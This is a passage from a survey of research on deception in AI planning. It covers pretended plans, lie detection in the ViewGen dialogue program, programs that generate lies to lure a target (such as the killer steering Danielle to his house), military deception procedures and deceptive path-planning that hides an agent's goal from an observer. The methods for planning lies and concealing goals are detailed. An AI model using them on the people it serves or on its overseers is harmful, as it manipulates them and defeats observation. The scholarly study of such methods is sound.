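The question about obstacles is easy to misapply, because deceivers also change their plans when something goes wrong. If the Church Road house is sold and the Mill Lane seller hears about it, Clara will have to pretend to be interested in a third house, which will look like a determined house hunt. An obstacle that only Clara knows about is more informative. Suppose the bank tells her in confidence that it won't lend on the Church Road house. An honest buyer would have to find another lender or another house, but Clara can ignore the news because the Mill Lane seller is still worried. A rumour that she isn't a serious buyer, however,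 would be a minor nuisance to an honest buyer who was about to sign, while Clara would have to counter it quickly.

Eventually the Mill Lane seller lowers the price, and Clara stops returning calls from Church Road. This is weaker evidence than it seems that she was only pretending to want the Church Road house, because someone who sincerely liked both houses and slightly preferred Mill Lane would stop returning calls too. If Clara instead signed for the Church Road house after the Mill Lane price came down, that would be strong evidence that she meant to buy it.

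Grosz and Kraus call their specification normative. It describes how to build an agent that acts rationally, and they don't claim to have fully described how people behave when they collaborate. The four tests have the same limitation, because plenty of honest people forget to ring the bank, promise the same money twice and give up at the first difficulty. The tests are most reliable for an artificial planner whose working state the modeller can inspect. An onlooker sees only outward signs, and a deceiver can produce some of them by paying for a survey.

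### Hard cases

Newman and Bruce (1984), in *Interpretation and manipulation in human plans*, returned to deception as part of social interaction and social perception. The two-part definition from Bruce's earlier report can already handle most awkward cases, as long as the modeller records whose plan it is, whom it is meant to convince, and when.

Suppose that Clara had really chosen Church Road, told the Mill Lane seller, and changed her mind a week later. Her plan was real when she announced it. People tend to stick to their intentions, but they can reconsider them, and dropping a plan doesn't show that it was never sincere. If she then decides to leave the seller with his outdated belief because it might bring his price down, the plan becomes a pretended one then, even if she says nothing more. If she merely forgets to tell him, he has a false belief about her plans, but she isn't pretending.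 All three versions could look the same to him. Players of the board game Diplomacy often face this difficulty when an ally breaks a promise.

A backup plan is harder to classify. For example, Clara prefers the Mill Lane house but would buy the one on Church Road if the Mill Lane seller refused to lower the price. She checks that the bank would lend on either house, keeps her deposit free for whichever she buys, and raises her offer on Church Road when a rival appears. When the Mill Lane price falls, she drops Church Road. She passes every test except the last, which she fails by doing what her backup plan requires.

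Whether a house buyer is deceiving the seller depends on what she wants him to believe. Suppose she plans to buy another house, on Church Road, if he won't lower his price. She is telling the truth if she says "If you won't come down, I'll buy the other one", but if she says "I've decided on Church Road", she is pretending that she plans to buy that house whatever happens. If a modeller records both plans as "buy the Church Road house", the same plan will seem both real and pretended. Storing the condition as part of the plan removes the contradiction.

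Events can also cause someone to carry out a plan that she was only pretending to have. Suppose that Ruth's neighbour happens to have taken in a parcel for her and Sam that morning. After the party, Ruth and Sam carry it home, so every step of the invented errand has taken place. The plan was still pretended when Ruth proposed it, but a program that classified plans by their outcomes would classify it as real.

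If someone else buys the Mill Lane house and Clara's lease is about to run out, she may have to buy the Church Road house after all. Her plan to buy it becomes real when she decides to, and she will then start thinking about the piano. Before that, she may spend a gloomy evening expecting to live there without having decided to, which is roughly Martin's position in the election.

Keeping up a pretence sometimes forces the deceiver to do more than she planned. If the Mill Lane seller doubts that Clara is serious, Clara may pay a surveyor to inspect the Church Road house. She hadn't intended to do that but now she does, so this step changes from pretended to real. The whole plan is still pretended, because she is paying for the survey to get the Mill Lane house.

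O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi", Bruce's example of parallel deception, fits his definition imperfectly. He only names the story and doesn't identify the two pretended plans. The wife, Della, and the husband, Jim, each hide a real plan to buy the other a Christmas present, but it is much less clear that either wants the other to believe in a particular false plan. The best candidate is a plan to carry on as usual, with Della keeping her hair and Jim his watch. If that counts, nearly everybody who keeps a secret has a pretended plan, and the distinction between pretence and concealment disappears. It seems better to call the story parallel concealment.

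The couple's good intentions don't affect this verdict, since Ruth is just as well-meaning and her errand is clearly a pretended plan. But Ruth needs Sam to walk next door, while Della only needs Jim to remain ignorant until Christmas. Jim never reaches a point where he has done what Della wanted and she can stop, so the test of whether she carries on afterwards doesn't help here.

The definition needs both parts because of open make-believe. When a girl invites her aunt to fly to the moon in a cardboard box, she doesn't intend to go, but she isn't trying to make her aunt believe that she does. Both know it is a game, and each knows that the other knows. In Bruce's terms, the flight belongs in their mutual belief space, marked as hypothetical.

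Her little brother, who is watching, may believe the game and go and pack a bag. If the girl notices and tells him to hurry because the rocket is leaving, she has a pretended plan towards him but is still only playing with her aunt. Clara's plan also has a second audience, the owner of the Church Road house. He won't show her the house unless he thinks she may buy it, and he is spending his Saturday on a negotiation he knows nothing about.

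### Telling deception from an honest mistake

So far the modeller has known what the agent intends, but an observer usually has to start from something the agent says. A false statement may be a lie or a mistake. ViewGen, a dialogue program developed in the 1990s, distinguishes the two by comparing what a speaker says with the beliefs it already attributes to the speaker.

ViewGen keeps nested records of what other agents believe and want, which it fills in by "ascription". By default, it ascribes common beliefs to other agents. It also uses stereotypes, such as ascribing medical knowledge to a doctor. Contrary evidence blocks either kind of ascription.

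ViewGen also uses a stereotype to interpret statements. When a speaker informs ViewGen of something, the program ascribes to the speaker a belief in the claim and a desire for ViewGen to believe it. Whether ViewGen then accepts the claim depends on whether the speaker is reliable and whether there is evidence against the claim.

Suppose David says, "Mark isn't here," when ViewGen's own records show that Mark is. The program's conclusion depends on what it has already recorded about David.

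| ViewGen's record of David's beliefs | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| David believes that Mark is here. | David is being deceptive. |
| David believes that Mark isn't here. | David is honestly mistaken. |
| Nothing about where David thinks Mark is. | ViewGen can't tell. |
| David believes that Mark is here, and David also believes that ViewGen knows he believes this. | David is neither lying nor mistaken, and means something other than what he says. |

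When David is being deceptive, ViewGen's existing record of his beliefs blocks it from ascribing to him the belief that Mark isn't there. The program still records that David wants it to believe Mark is absent, since nothing blocks that ascription, and adds that David wants it to believe that he thinks so too. When David is honestly mistaken, his statement agrees with the beliefs ViewGen had already ascribed to him, and the program can record his belief without adopting it.

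The last row covers irony. In a worked example, ViewGen has deleted a subdirectory that David needed, and a user, Simon, remarks that David will be happy. ViewGen can infer that Simon believes the opposite. That alone would suggest deception, but ViewGen can also infer that Simon expects it to know what he really thinks. A liar needs the hearer to remain unaware of his real belief, so the program rules out a lie and looks for another meaning. Similarly, the girl with the cardboard box expects her aunt to know that she isn't really leaving.

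ViewGen's examples are about facts such as where Mark is. The method needs some changes to handle plans, because David can easily be wrong about where Mark is, but Clara is unlikely to be wrong about whether she intends to buy a house. If she is honestly mistaken about her plan, the mistake is more likely to be about whether it will work. The observer also has to allow for a change of mind, which has no close counterpart in Mark's case. ViewGen could infer deception only if it already had a record that Clara doesn't intend to buy. The four tests could help supply that record. For instance, if the Mill Lane seller found out that Clara's deposit was already committed to his own house, he would have a reason to doubt her before she announced anything.

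Once ViewGen has classified a statement as deceptive, it looks for the purpose of the deception. It assumes that the speaker expects to succeed, and searches for a plan that leads from the speaker's beliefs and the deceptive statement to a goal that such a speaker might have. It does the same for honest statements. If the plan it finds is longer than the shortest route to the goal, the program ascribes further goals to the speaker to explain the detour. This could be useful in Clara's case. If she only wanted the Church Road house, she would have no need to tell the Mill Lane seller about it, so telling him suggests that she wants something from him.

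ViewGen's designers acknowledge that their definition of deception is too strict for most real cases. The program seldom has the beliefs about beliefs that it needs to recognise a lie, and a liar won't help it acquire them. The definition also covers only one statement at a time. They point out that a speaker may establish a claim early in a conversation to support the main deception later, or may steer the talk away from the subject. Clara, for example, could spend a fortnight making accurate remarks about the garden and the schools on Church Road without ever saying that she meant to live there.

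## Constructing a pretended plan that gets someone to act

Bruce's diagrams of the fox begin after the fox has thought of breakfast as a pretended plan. A program that has to come up with such a plan itself can start from the desired action, the rooster leaving the tree, and work backwards to an activity that includes this action and that a rooster would welcome. Ordinary planning programs also work backwards from a goal, but here another agent must take the crucial action. He will do so only for his own reasons, and he may prefer to do something else.

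### Getting Mary away from the television

Siblings John and Mary want to watch different programmes at the same time on the only television in the house. John threatens to hit Mary, Mary tells their mother, and their mother sends John to his room. Taylor (1984) uses this story in *Intent to Deceive* to show what is wrong with open conflict. Mary could see what John was trying to do, so she could counter it. In a second version, John mentions that he has seen several girls going to the theatre, where Robert Redford is making a public appearance. Mary leaves at once and John watches his programme.

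Taylor builds John's deception by replacing his goal with a series of others, each of which would serve the one before. He calls the methods of replacement "deception types". A separate set of "enablement types" makes the result believable. John's reasoning goes like this:

1. John wants to watch his programme, so he has to stop Mary from watching hers.
2. To watch television, Mary has to be near the set. One deception type picks out a simple precondition of this kind, such as being in a certain place or having control of an object, and makes its removal the new goal. John now has to get Mary out of the room.
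3. Another type, "posit better goal", gives Mary something she would rather do. Taylor suggests keeping the goal she already has and changing a detail. Mary wants entertainment, so John looks for entertainment that is somewhere else and more interesting than her programme. Seeing Robert Redford at the theatre meets both conditions.
4. Mary still has to believe that Redford is there. John uses the enablement type "others say or do", and tells her that other girls are going.

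The remaining enablement types are paying a compliment, doing a favour, claiming expert knowledge, and describing a past experience in convincing detail.

John could have told Mary that the television was broken, which is another of Taylor's deception types, but that lie is about the thing they are quarrelling over. Taylor thinks Mary is less likely to connect a reason for going out with the quarrel, because nearly every plan requires a person to be somewhere. Each replacement makes what John says less obviously related to what he wants. Taylor would keep adding replacements until the deception is believable, but he gives no test for when it is.

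The distance may not protect John if his timing makes Mary suspicious. She knows that he wanted the television a minute ago, so if she wonders why he has suddenly become helpful, she can easily guess. Taylor recognises that deception works best when the target thinks the deceiver wishes her well, so a quarrel is a poor time to try it. Mary might also do something that John hasn't allowed for, such as ringing the theatre before she leaves.

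John's news about Redford involves only a minimal pretended plan, in which he is doing his sister a favour. The deception type "instantiate common context" is much closer to what Ruth and the fox do. Taylor uses "context" to mean an activity that people commonly do. The deceiver searches the target's familiar activities for one that includes the action he wants from the target as a step or precondition. He proposes or starts this activity and continues it "UNTIL the deception goal is reached".

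Ruth could have found her errand this way. She wants Sam at the neighbour's house, so she considers what usually takes him there. He collects parcels, returns borrowed tools, and feeds the cat when the neighbour is away. Feeding the cat won't work, because the neighbour has to be at home for the party. Either of the other errands would, and Ruth has little to invent because Sam knows how errands go and will fill in most of the steps himself. She doesn't have to make sure he could finish the errand, and what happens after they reach the neighbour's door matters only if Sam is likely to ask about it on the way.

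This gives Bruce's persuasion strategy part of the search it lacked. Taylor doesn't say, though, how a program would choose between the parcel and the ladder, or how it would get a list of Sam's habits. A familiar activity also has a weakness as a pretence, because the target knows other ways of doing it. Sam may offer to fetch the parcel tomorrow with the car, or ask the neighbour to bring it round. Ruth then needs a reason why Sam has to fetch it himself tonight.

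Taylor lists eight deception types and five enablement types, and calculates that they give 40 possible deceptions for any situation, though he says only a few are acceptable in most cases. The figure counts pairs of one deception type and one enablement type, so it leaves out John's deception, which uses two deception types in a row. Counting such sequences would add 320. Each combination is only an outline, and the details have to come from elsewhere. For example, "posit better goal" with "others say or do" doesn't specify Robert Redford, and a program would need a good deal of information about Mary to choose him.

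Taylor was still writing the program. He intended it to run through the whole grid of combinations to find which ones produce deceptions like those that people think of. He had also noticed that his types did not cover a third version of the story, in which John hides the television guide and then tells Mary that her programme has been cancelled. Taylor asks how John knew to hide the guide. To answer that, a program has to represent what Mary could find out for herself.

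### Planning on the target's behalf

Danielle's car has broken down, and she is walking to a petrol station to telephone for help. A passer-by, who is a serial killer, tells her that the telephone there is out of order but that she can use the one in his house nearby.

*Strategic Deception in Agents* (Christian, 2004), a master's thesis supervised by R. Michael Young, uses this example to introduce a program that works out what the killer should say. Danielle's goal is to have her car towed, and the killer's "ulterior goal" is for her to be in his house. The program produces a list of statements for him to make, which may be true or false. In this case there are three: the house has a telephone (true), that telephone works (false), and the one at the petrol station doesn't (also false). Danielle then makes her own plan and walks to the house without knowing that he wanted her to. Christian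 and Young also published a paper on this work.

The program predicts what she will do using a model of her goal, the actions open to her, the facts she is sure of, and the beliefs someone could talk her out of. The model also includes observation rules, which define what she will notice and when. For example, one rule might be that anyone in a room can see what is in it. The program assumes she will choose the shortest plan she can find and abandon it as soon as she discovers a lie or finds she can't take the next step.

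In outline, the program does the following:

1. It looks for a plan that the target would expect to achieve her goal, and that on the way passes through a moment when all the deceiver's ulterior goals hold. This is the candidate plan. It may depend on lies, but every step must have a point for the target.
2. It checks that the target would not discover any of the lies before that moment, whether by seeing the truth or by trying to do something that turns out to be impossible.
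3. It lists what the target needs to hear in order to think of the candidate plan.
4. It adds this information to the target's beliefs in the model, and looks for competing plans. A competing plan would achieve her goal in the same number of steps or fewer, without giving the deceiver what he wants.
5. When it finds one, it looks for a belief on which the competing plan depends and which the deceiver can deny without being found out too soon. The denial goes on the list of statements.
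6. It keeps looking for competing plans until the time allowed runs out. If it finds one that it can't counter, it repairs the candidate plan or finds a new one.

John was carrying out step 2 when he hid the television guide. Christian's deceiver can only talk and can't hide anything himself, so the candidate plan has to keep the target away from the evidence. How it does this may change during the plan. If she mustn't see inside a box, she could be in another room at first, and later in the same room with the lid shut.

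The search for a candidate plan starts from the target's goal and adds actions one at a time, giving each unfinished plan a score, where lower is better. An ordinary planner's score estimates how much work remains. Christian adds to this estimate the number of actions needed to link the ulterior goals into the plan, and a penalty for lies that would be discovered too early.

He illustrates the second part with a target who could achieve her goal through a chain of five actions, a chain of ten, or a single action. In the five-action chain, the third action achieves the ulterior goal. The search works backwards, so it reaches that action at its third step, and the plan scores 5 + 3 = 8. In the ten-action chain, the last action achieves the ulterior goal, so the plan scores 10 + 1 = 11. The single action never achieves it and scores infinity. The program therefore starts with the five-action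 chain. But the target prefers short plans and will choose the single action if she knows about it, so the program has to return to that action later as a competing plan.

### Closing off the alternatives

Christian works one example through the whole program. A target wants to carry a key to a certain room, which I will call the office. The deceiver wants him to stand in another room, the trap, holding the key. The key is in room A, which has doors to the entrance, room B and the trap. The target starts in the entrance. Room B leads on to the office, but the trap does not. Moving to a neighbouring room takes one step, and so does picking up the key.

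| Target's plan | Cost | Would it work? | Does it serve the deceiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A, take the key, go to B, go to the office | 4 | Yes | No |
| Go to A, take the key, go to the trap, go to the office | 4 | No, the trap has no door to the office | Yes |

The deceiver's first lie is that the trap has a door to the office. The target will discover that there is no door when he gets there, but by then he will be in the trap with the key, so the program allows the lie.

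The two plans now tie at four steps, and the target might choose either. The deceiver therefore has to remove a belief that the route through B depends on. It denies that B leads to the office, which the target could check only from B or the office. Denying that A leads to B wouldn't work, because the target has to go to A for the key and would see the door. This second lie leaves the route through the trap as his best plan. The deceiver also tells him, truthfully, where the key is.

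Suppose that room A had a door straight to the office. The target would then have a plan of only three steps, and he would see the door while fetching the key, so a lie about the door would not last long enough. The program would have to look for another candidate plan and might not find one. More generally, Christian says that the more the target knows, the more competing plans there are, and that a target who knows enough cannot be misled.

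The program may also miss a competing plan, because it searches incompletely to save time, while the target in the model always finds the shortest plan. Christian accepts this because people who plan deceptions make the same mistake. A more serious limitation is that the program judges plans only by their length. Walking to the petrol station and phoning takes two steps, and so does walking to the killer's house and phoning. Christian remarks that Danielle might prefer any plan that doesn't rely on a stranger, but the number of steps doesn't reflect that preference. The program also won't predict that she might go back and wait in the car, unless someone has included waiting among her possible actions.

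Christian assumes that an earlier process has already picked out the lies the target would accept, and the program then works out which of them would be useful. This treats each statement separately, although several believable statements can be suspicious together. A stranger might plausibly know that a telephone is out of order, or offer the use of his own. If the same man does both, a cautious person might notice that his news has left her with no alternative to his offer. Countering more competing plans makes this worse, because each added lie rules out another option that doesn't suit the deceiver. In Christian's model, Danielle can't notice this pattern because she has no beliefs about what the passer-by wants.

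For the same reason, the program constructs a plan for Danielle to have, but not a full pretended plan. It leaves out the plan she would attribute to the killer, which is to help a stranded driver, even though his advice makes sense only if she believes he has that plan. A modeller could add it by writing down the helpful stranger's plan and allowing only statements that such a person would be in a position to make.

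Christian reports no experiments and gives no figures to support his statement that the program produces the desired output "in a significant number of cases". He proposes testing it on a large set of randomly varied problems, comparing its lies with those that people invent for the same situations, and asking people to judge whether its lies would work. He explains that standard planning problems are hard to adapt because someone has to add the target's beliefs, the observation rules and the ulterior goals, and those choices affect whether a deception is possible. The example with the key shows how the method works, but it was built to have a solution, so it can't show how often other problems would have one.

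### Deceptions that serve a larger aim

A general gains little from misleading an enemy about where his army is going if the enemy's troops are still in its way. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar criticism of much of the recent work on deceptive programs, which treats deception as an end in itself. In that work, an agent chooses the action or plan that most misleads an observer, and it succeeds to the extent that the observer becomes worse at recognising the agent's goal. Military deceptions usually serve a further aim, and may require many actions that fit together over a long period.

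In the manuals for human planners that Benke and colleagues summarise, planners start with the aim, then specify how the target should react, and only then decide what to show and what to hide. They carry out the deception, watch how the target responds, and repeat the steps until they achieve the aim.

The paper turns this into a procedure for an artificial agent. The agent first plans as if its opponent were willing to cooperate, to find out what the opponent would have to do for the agent to succeed. It then works out what the opponent would have to believe to do that. Finally, it looks for things it could use to create those beliefs, such as a radar jammer or a gap in the opponent's attention.

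These steps can be applied to the Trojan Horse, which the paper mentions as an example. Cooperative Trojans would open the gates to Greek soldiers. Real Trojans might drag in a wooden horse with soldiers inside if they believed that the Greeks had gone home and left it as an offering. In Virgil's version, the Greeks hide their fleet behind a nearby island and leave a man on the beach to explain the horse.

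Military planners call such a false account the "deception story". It sets out what they want the enemy to believe, so that they can make every ship, camp and radio message fit it. In Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944, the story included an invasion at Calais. A deception story about one's own intentions is a pretended plan, written out in enough detail for many people to act on it consistently.

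Benke and colleagues consider Christian and Young's planner unsuitable for outright enemies, because it looks for a plan that achieves both parties' goals. This objection seems too strong, because the plan has to achieve the target's goals only in the world as she wrongly believes it to be. Danielle, for example, never actually gets her car towed. Similarly, a commander who expects an invasion at Calais will keep his troops there to repel it. He believes this plan will achieve his goal, but it actually achieves the invader's.

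The bigger difficulty is that enemies don't take each other's advice. The Trojans would hardly have believed a Greek messenger who announced that the war was over, so the Greeks had to let them see an empty beach. An enemy also knows from the start that their interests conflict, so a pretended plan to do him a kindness would make him suspicious. The Greeks' pretended plan was to go home, which tired soldiers might want to do for their own sake.

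Because the proposed agent keeps watching its opponent, it could respond to a plan it had not foreseen, whereas Christian's deceiver makes his statements only once. The agent would be less able to deal with an opponent who had recognised the deception and was hiding the fact. Benke and colleagues describe the procedure in a position paper and had not implemented it. They suggest that existing planning techniques could generate varied opponent behaviours and the beliefs behind them, and they leave the discovery of exploitable weaknesses to future work.

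### Characters who act on false beliefs

Programs that generate stories face a related problem. The author wants the plot to reach a certain ending, but each character needs reasons for what he does. If the plot requires a character to walk into an ambush, the program has to give him a false belief that makes going there seem sensible.

*Generating Stories that Include Failed Actions by Modeling False Character Beliefs* (Thorne and Young, 2017) describes HeadSpace, a story planner whose characters can attempt impossible actions. For each action, the program records separately what must be true and what the character must believe. In the paper's example, Dolores is in a locked jail cell with a revolver that she wrongly thinks is loaded. She fires at the lock and nothing happens. She then becomes unsure of everything she had assumed in taking the shot, including where she is. Thorne and Young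 admit that this is too much doubt. She looks around, checks the gun, loads it, shoots the lock off and walks out.

Nobody has deceived Dolores, but a jailer who had told her that the gun was loaded would have delayed her by six actions. Unlike Christian's target, who stops when she discovers a lie, Dolores starts to repair her plan, so a deceiver who needs her to stay in the cell would have to think about what she will do next. HeadSpace couldn't model that reasoning, because its characters have no beliefs about other characters' beliefs and, in this version, no intentions.

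Thorne and Young describe an earlier system by Teutenberg and Porteous (2015) that lets one character manipulate another's beliefs and get him to act against his own interests, but leaves out any action that could not succeed. Such a story could have Danielle walk to the killer's house but not pick up the dead telephone.

*Sabre* (Ware and Siler, 2021) describes a planner that models characters' intentions and nested beliefs, with no fixed limit on the depth of nesting. Every action has to make sense to the character who takes it. In one story, Tom needs medicine for his grandmother, and he walks to the market because he can imagine buying some there and taking it home. His plan relies on the merchant, so selling must also make sense to her, and it does because she wants his coin. He can't plan on her giving him the medicine for nothing. The same rule would let a deceiver tell a lie if he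 could imagine the target acting on it for the target's own reasons.

Sabre avoids Christian's problem with competing plans because a single program controls all the characters. If Danielle has equally good reasons to walk to the petrol station and to the house, the program can send her to whichever suits the plot. This is fine for a story, where she only has to behave plausibly, but a real deceiver doesn't control her and has to make going to the house her best option.

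Pretending to have a goal is harder in Sabre. Each character has a utility function, a rule that scores how good a situation is for that character, and the planner uses the same rule when other characters predict that character's actions. A rooster in Sabre would therefore know how much the fox enjoys eating roosters. To let the fox pass as a friendly host, the writer would have to add a fact such as "the fox is friendly", make the fox's preferences depend on it, and give the rooster a false belief about it. Writers also have to define the act of lying and its effect on the hearer. Sabre can't model a rooster who is unsure about the invitation, because its characters must always believe either that something is true or that it is false.

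Keeping track of so many beliefs also takes time. Sabre solved some small test problems in milliseconds, but it took an average of 6.2 hours to find a first solution to the problems based on Tom's story, which have four characters.

Two more recent papers also start from what the deceiver wants the target to do or believe. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies how to alter a robot's sensor readings, within a limited budget, to lead it to one of several places chosen in advance. This is close to Christian's method, but it uses false readings instead of false statements, and the robot is mistaken about its surroundings rather than about anyone's plan. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) concerns two players with directly opposed interests. One can't attend to everything and must choose which sensors to use, and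 the other selects actions that exploit the resulting beliefs. The paper leaves to future work longer planning horizons, over which the deceiver would create and maintain the other player's blindness before using it.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether language models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. It builds on ExploreToM, an earlier test that generates short stories from random actions and automatically tracks what each character knows. For instance, if Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the kitchen, the test can include a question about whether Anne knows the apple is salted. A deceiver would also have to predict what Anne will do as a result.

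## Choosing actions that fit the pretended plan

Moira fishes for lobster and has found a good ground off Gull Island. Duncan, who keeps his boat in the same harbour, wants to know where she goes and can follow her on his radar. They haven't spoken for years, so if Moira wants him to think that she fishes off Seal Island, she has to convince him by the way she steers.

Gull Island is ten miles from the harbour, Seal Island is eight, and the islands are six miles apart. There is open water between all three places, so the shortest route between any two is a straight line. Moira has to reach Gull Island in the end, and every extra mile uses fuel. To choose a route, she needs to know what Duncan will conclude from each position of her boat.

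### Inferring a goal from a route

Early programs for goal recognition compared observed actions with a library of known plans. In 2009 Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with an ordinary planning program. Their method assumes that people tend to act optimally to the best of their knowledge, an assumption that *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) calls the principle of rationality.

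For each goal the agent might have, the planning program finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If including those actions raises the plan's cost a lot, the agent probably has a different goal. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) describes the probabilistic version. The observer starts with a prior probability for each goal and updates it with Bayes' rule, using the cost difference to estimate how likely the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal.

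Duncan can do something similar with a chart and a ruler. For each island, he works out how much longer Moira's trip would be through her present position than by the best route. Suppose he sees her halfway along the straight line to Gull Island, with five miles behind her and five to go. If she is bound for Gull, she has added no distance to her trip. That point is also five miles from Seal Island, so if she is bound for Seal, her trip will be ten miles instead of eight.

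A common formula turns these detours into probabilities by giving each goal a weight equal to its prior probability times e^(−β × detour), then dividing each weight by the total. β reflects how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. In *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020), the modeller tunes β to how optimal the agent is judged to be. If β is 1 and Duncan initially thinks the islands equally likely, each extra mile of detour divides an island's weight by about 2.7.

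| Where Duncan sees the boat | Detour if bound for Gull (miles) | Detour if bound for Seal (miles) | Probability of Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the harbour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Halfway along the straight line to Gull | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| At Seal Island | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Between the islands, 4 miles from Gull | 2.2 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Between the islands, 2 miles from Gull | 0.9 | 4.9 | 98% |

Moira's route to any of these points makes no difference, because any detour adds the same distance for both islands and cancels out. For each goal, Duncan needs only the distance from the boat to the goal, minus the distance from the harbour to the goal. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina introduced this shortcut in 2017 and found that it gives almost the same probabilities as Ramírez and Geffner's method. The shortcut also lets an observer or a deceiver work out the probabilities for every point on the map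 before anybody sets off.

Other researchers have used the ratio of the two costs instead of the difference, so a two-mile detour counts for more on a short trip than on a long one.

### Showing a false goal and hiding the real one

In a second paper from the same year, *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) considered the problem from the traveller's perspective. In their motivating example, a convoy carries an important passenger to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. They wanted a path that would keep the observer from identifying the destination for as long as possible.

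They call a step truthful if the observer rates the real goal as more probable than every other goal at that point, and deceptive otherwise, including when the real goal ties for most probable. They took the distinction between simulation, or "showing the false", and dissimulation, or "hiding the real", from the military theorists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley. Simulation occurs when a false goal is more probable than the real one, and its size is the gap between the two probabilities. Dissimulation occurs whenever the real goal is not more probable than every other goal, so a deceptive step always hides the real goal and may also show a false one.

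They measure hiding by Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally probable. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, so a program that copied it would rank the steps in reverse. At Seal Island, Moira shows the false goal strongly, with a gap of 0.96, and the entropy is only about 0.13 bits because Duncan is nearly certain of that goal. At the point four miles from Gull, the gap is zero and the entropy is one bit.

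These lead to different mistakes. If Duncan is nearly certain of Seal Island, he sends his own boat there, but if he can't decide, he may still guess correctly. Masters and Sardina mention two earlier experiments that show the contrast. Shim and Arkin built robots that imitated squirrels hoarding food, and when a robot believed that a competitor was watching, it also visited empty caches. They kept their food significantly longer than robots that didn't deceive. Root and colleagues planned drone reconnaissance flights that passed over every road that could carry military traffic, so the enemy could not tell which road mattered.

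Only the robots gave their observer something false to believe. Hiding a goal among several possible ones is closer to concealment than to a pretended plan, even though the observer sees every move.

When an observer can see the whole journey, any path is truthful at its end because the traveller stops at the real goal. Every path therefore has a last deceptive point, which Masters and Sardina define as the deceptive step after which all remaining steps are truthful. They call a path strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful.

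The last deceptive point can come later than the point of departure. If Moira sails to Seal Island and continues without stopping, she departs from the pretended plan at the island. But under the formula, the island remains the more probable goal until she is two miles beyond it.

Masters and Sardina measure how late the last deceptive point comes by taking the shortest distance for the whole journey and subtracting the shortest distance from that point to the goal. The result is the useful progress the traveller made while the observer was still deceived. Counting the steps before the last deceptive point is a poorer measure. If one path has its last deceptive point at step 312 with 200 steps to go, and another has it at step 203 with 10 to go, the second traveller gets much nearer to her goal before revealing it. A traveller could also increase the step count indefinitely by circling the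 decoy.

### How close the deceiver can get

The shortest distance at which Moira can still be deceptive follows from the three distances on her chart. Let *a* be the distance from the start to the real goal, *b* the distance from the start to the decoy, and *c* the distance between the real goal and the decoy. At a given point on her route, let *x* be the distance left to the real goal and *y* the distance to the decoy.

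1. The point is deceptive if the decoy is at least as probable as the real goal. With equal priors, this means that *x* − *a* is at least as large as *y* − *b*.
2. So *y* is at most *x* − *a* + *b*.
3. Going from one goal to the other by way of this point can't be shorter than going directly, so *x* + *y* is at least *c*.
4. Putting the second line into the third gives 2*x* − *a* + *b* ≥ *c*, and therefore *x* ≥ (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2.

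For Moira this is (6 + 10 − 8) / 2 = 4 miles. She can reach this minimum only on the line between the islands, at the point where the table gives each island 50%. Once she is within four miles of Gull Island, Gull is the more probable goal whatever course she steers. If there are several decoys, she does this calculation for each and uses the decoy with the smallest result. Masters and Sardina call the true minimum the "radius of maximum probability". On a grid there may be no location at exactly the calculated distance, and the formula then gives only a lower bound on the radius.

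The formula also helps in choosing a decoy. Suppose there were a third island three miles beyond Gull on the same line from the harbour. The minimum distance would be (3 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 0, so Moira could sail straight to Gull and leave the two goals tied until she stopped. This would add no distance to her trip, though Duncan would only be undecided. Suppose instead that the decoy lay exactly on the way to Gull, four miles short of it. The minimum would be four miles, at the decoy, and the direct route would again add no distance. Ruth's errand has the same advantage, because the routes to the parcel and the party are identical.

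An observer who controls the layout can change it to make agents reveal their goals sooner. Keren and colleagues measured how far an agent can travel in a given layout without revealing its goal, and looked for changes that would shorten this distance. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in which blocking a single move reduced the distance from four steps to none, provided that the agent takes only shortest paths. Masters and Sardina point out that such changes can help an agent that is willing to make a detour, because it can unambiguously favour a false goal earlier.

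### Choosing the route

The direct route to Gull Island is ten miles, but it makes Gull the more probable goal from the start. Going to Seal Island and then on to Gull takes fourteen miles. If Moira steers straight for the point four miles from Gull and then turns, she sails about 12.2 miles and gets just as close to Gull before revealing her real goal. This saves nearly two miles, but Duncan is never confident that she is going to Seal Island. Halfway to the turning point, he gives it a probability of only 57%.

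On this chart, the 12.2-mile route is deceptive all the way to the turning point only because Seal is nearer the harbour than Gull. If their distances from the harbour were swapped, Moira could get within two miles of Gull before the last deceptive point, but a straight course to that point would make Gull slightly more probable almost all the way. To avoid this, she would have to bend her course towards Seal.

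Masters and Sardina tested four routes of this kind. The first goes to the decoy before the real goal. The second goes straight to the turning point, and the third does the same but keeps to the decoy's side whenever there is a choice of ways. The fourth takes the shortest path to the turning point that contains no truthful steps, which the program finds by excluding every truthful location from its search. They used 50 problems on video game maps, each problem with three false goals, and checked the paths at intervals up to the radius of maximum probability.

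| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% of the way to the radius | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% of paths | 40% | 12% |
| Through the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the turning point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| To the turning point, preferring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| To the turning point, without truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

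The path without truthful steps was on average 15% longer than the shortest path, compared with 74% for the path through the decoy. Preferring the decoy's side didn't help. Finding the path without truthful steps took about 700 times as long as finding the straight route to the turning point, because the program calculated the probabilities at each location as it went. It could save most of that time by mapping the probabilities beforehand.

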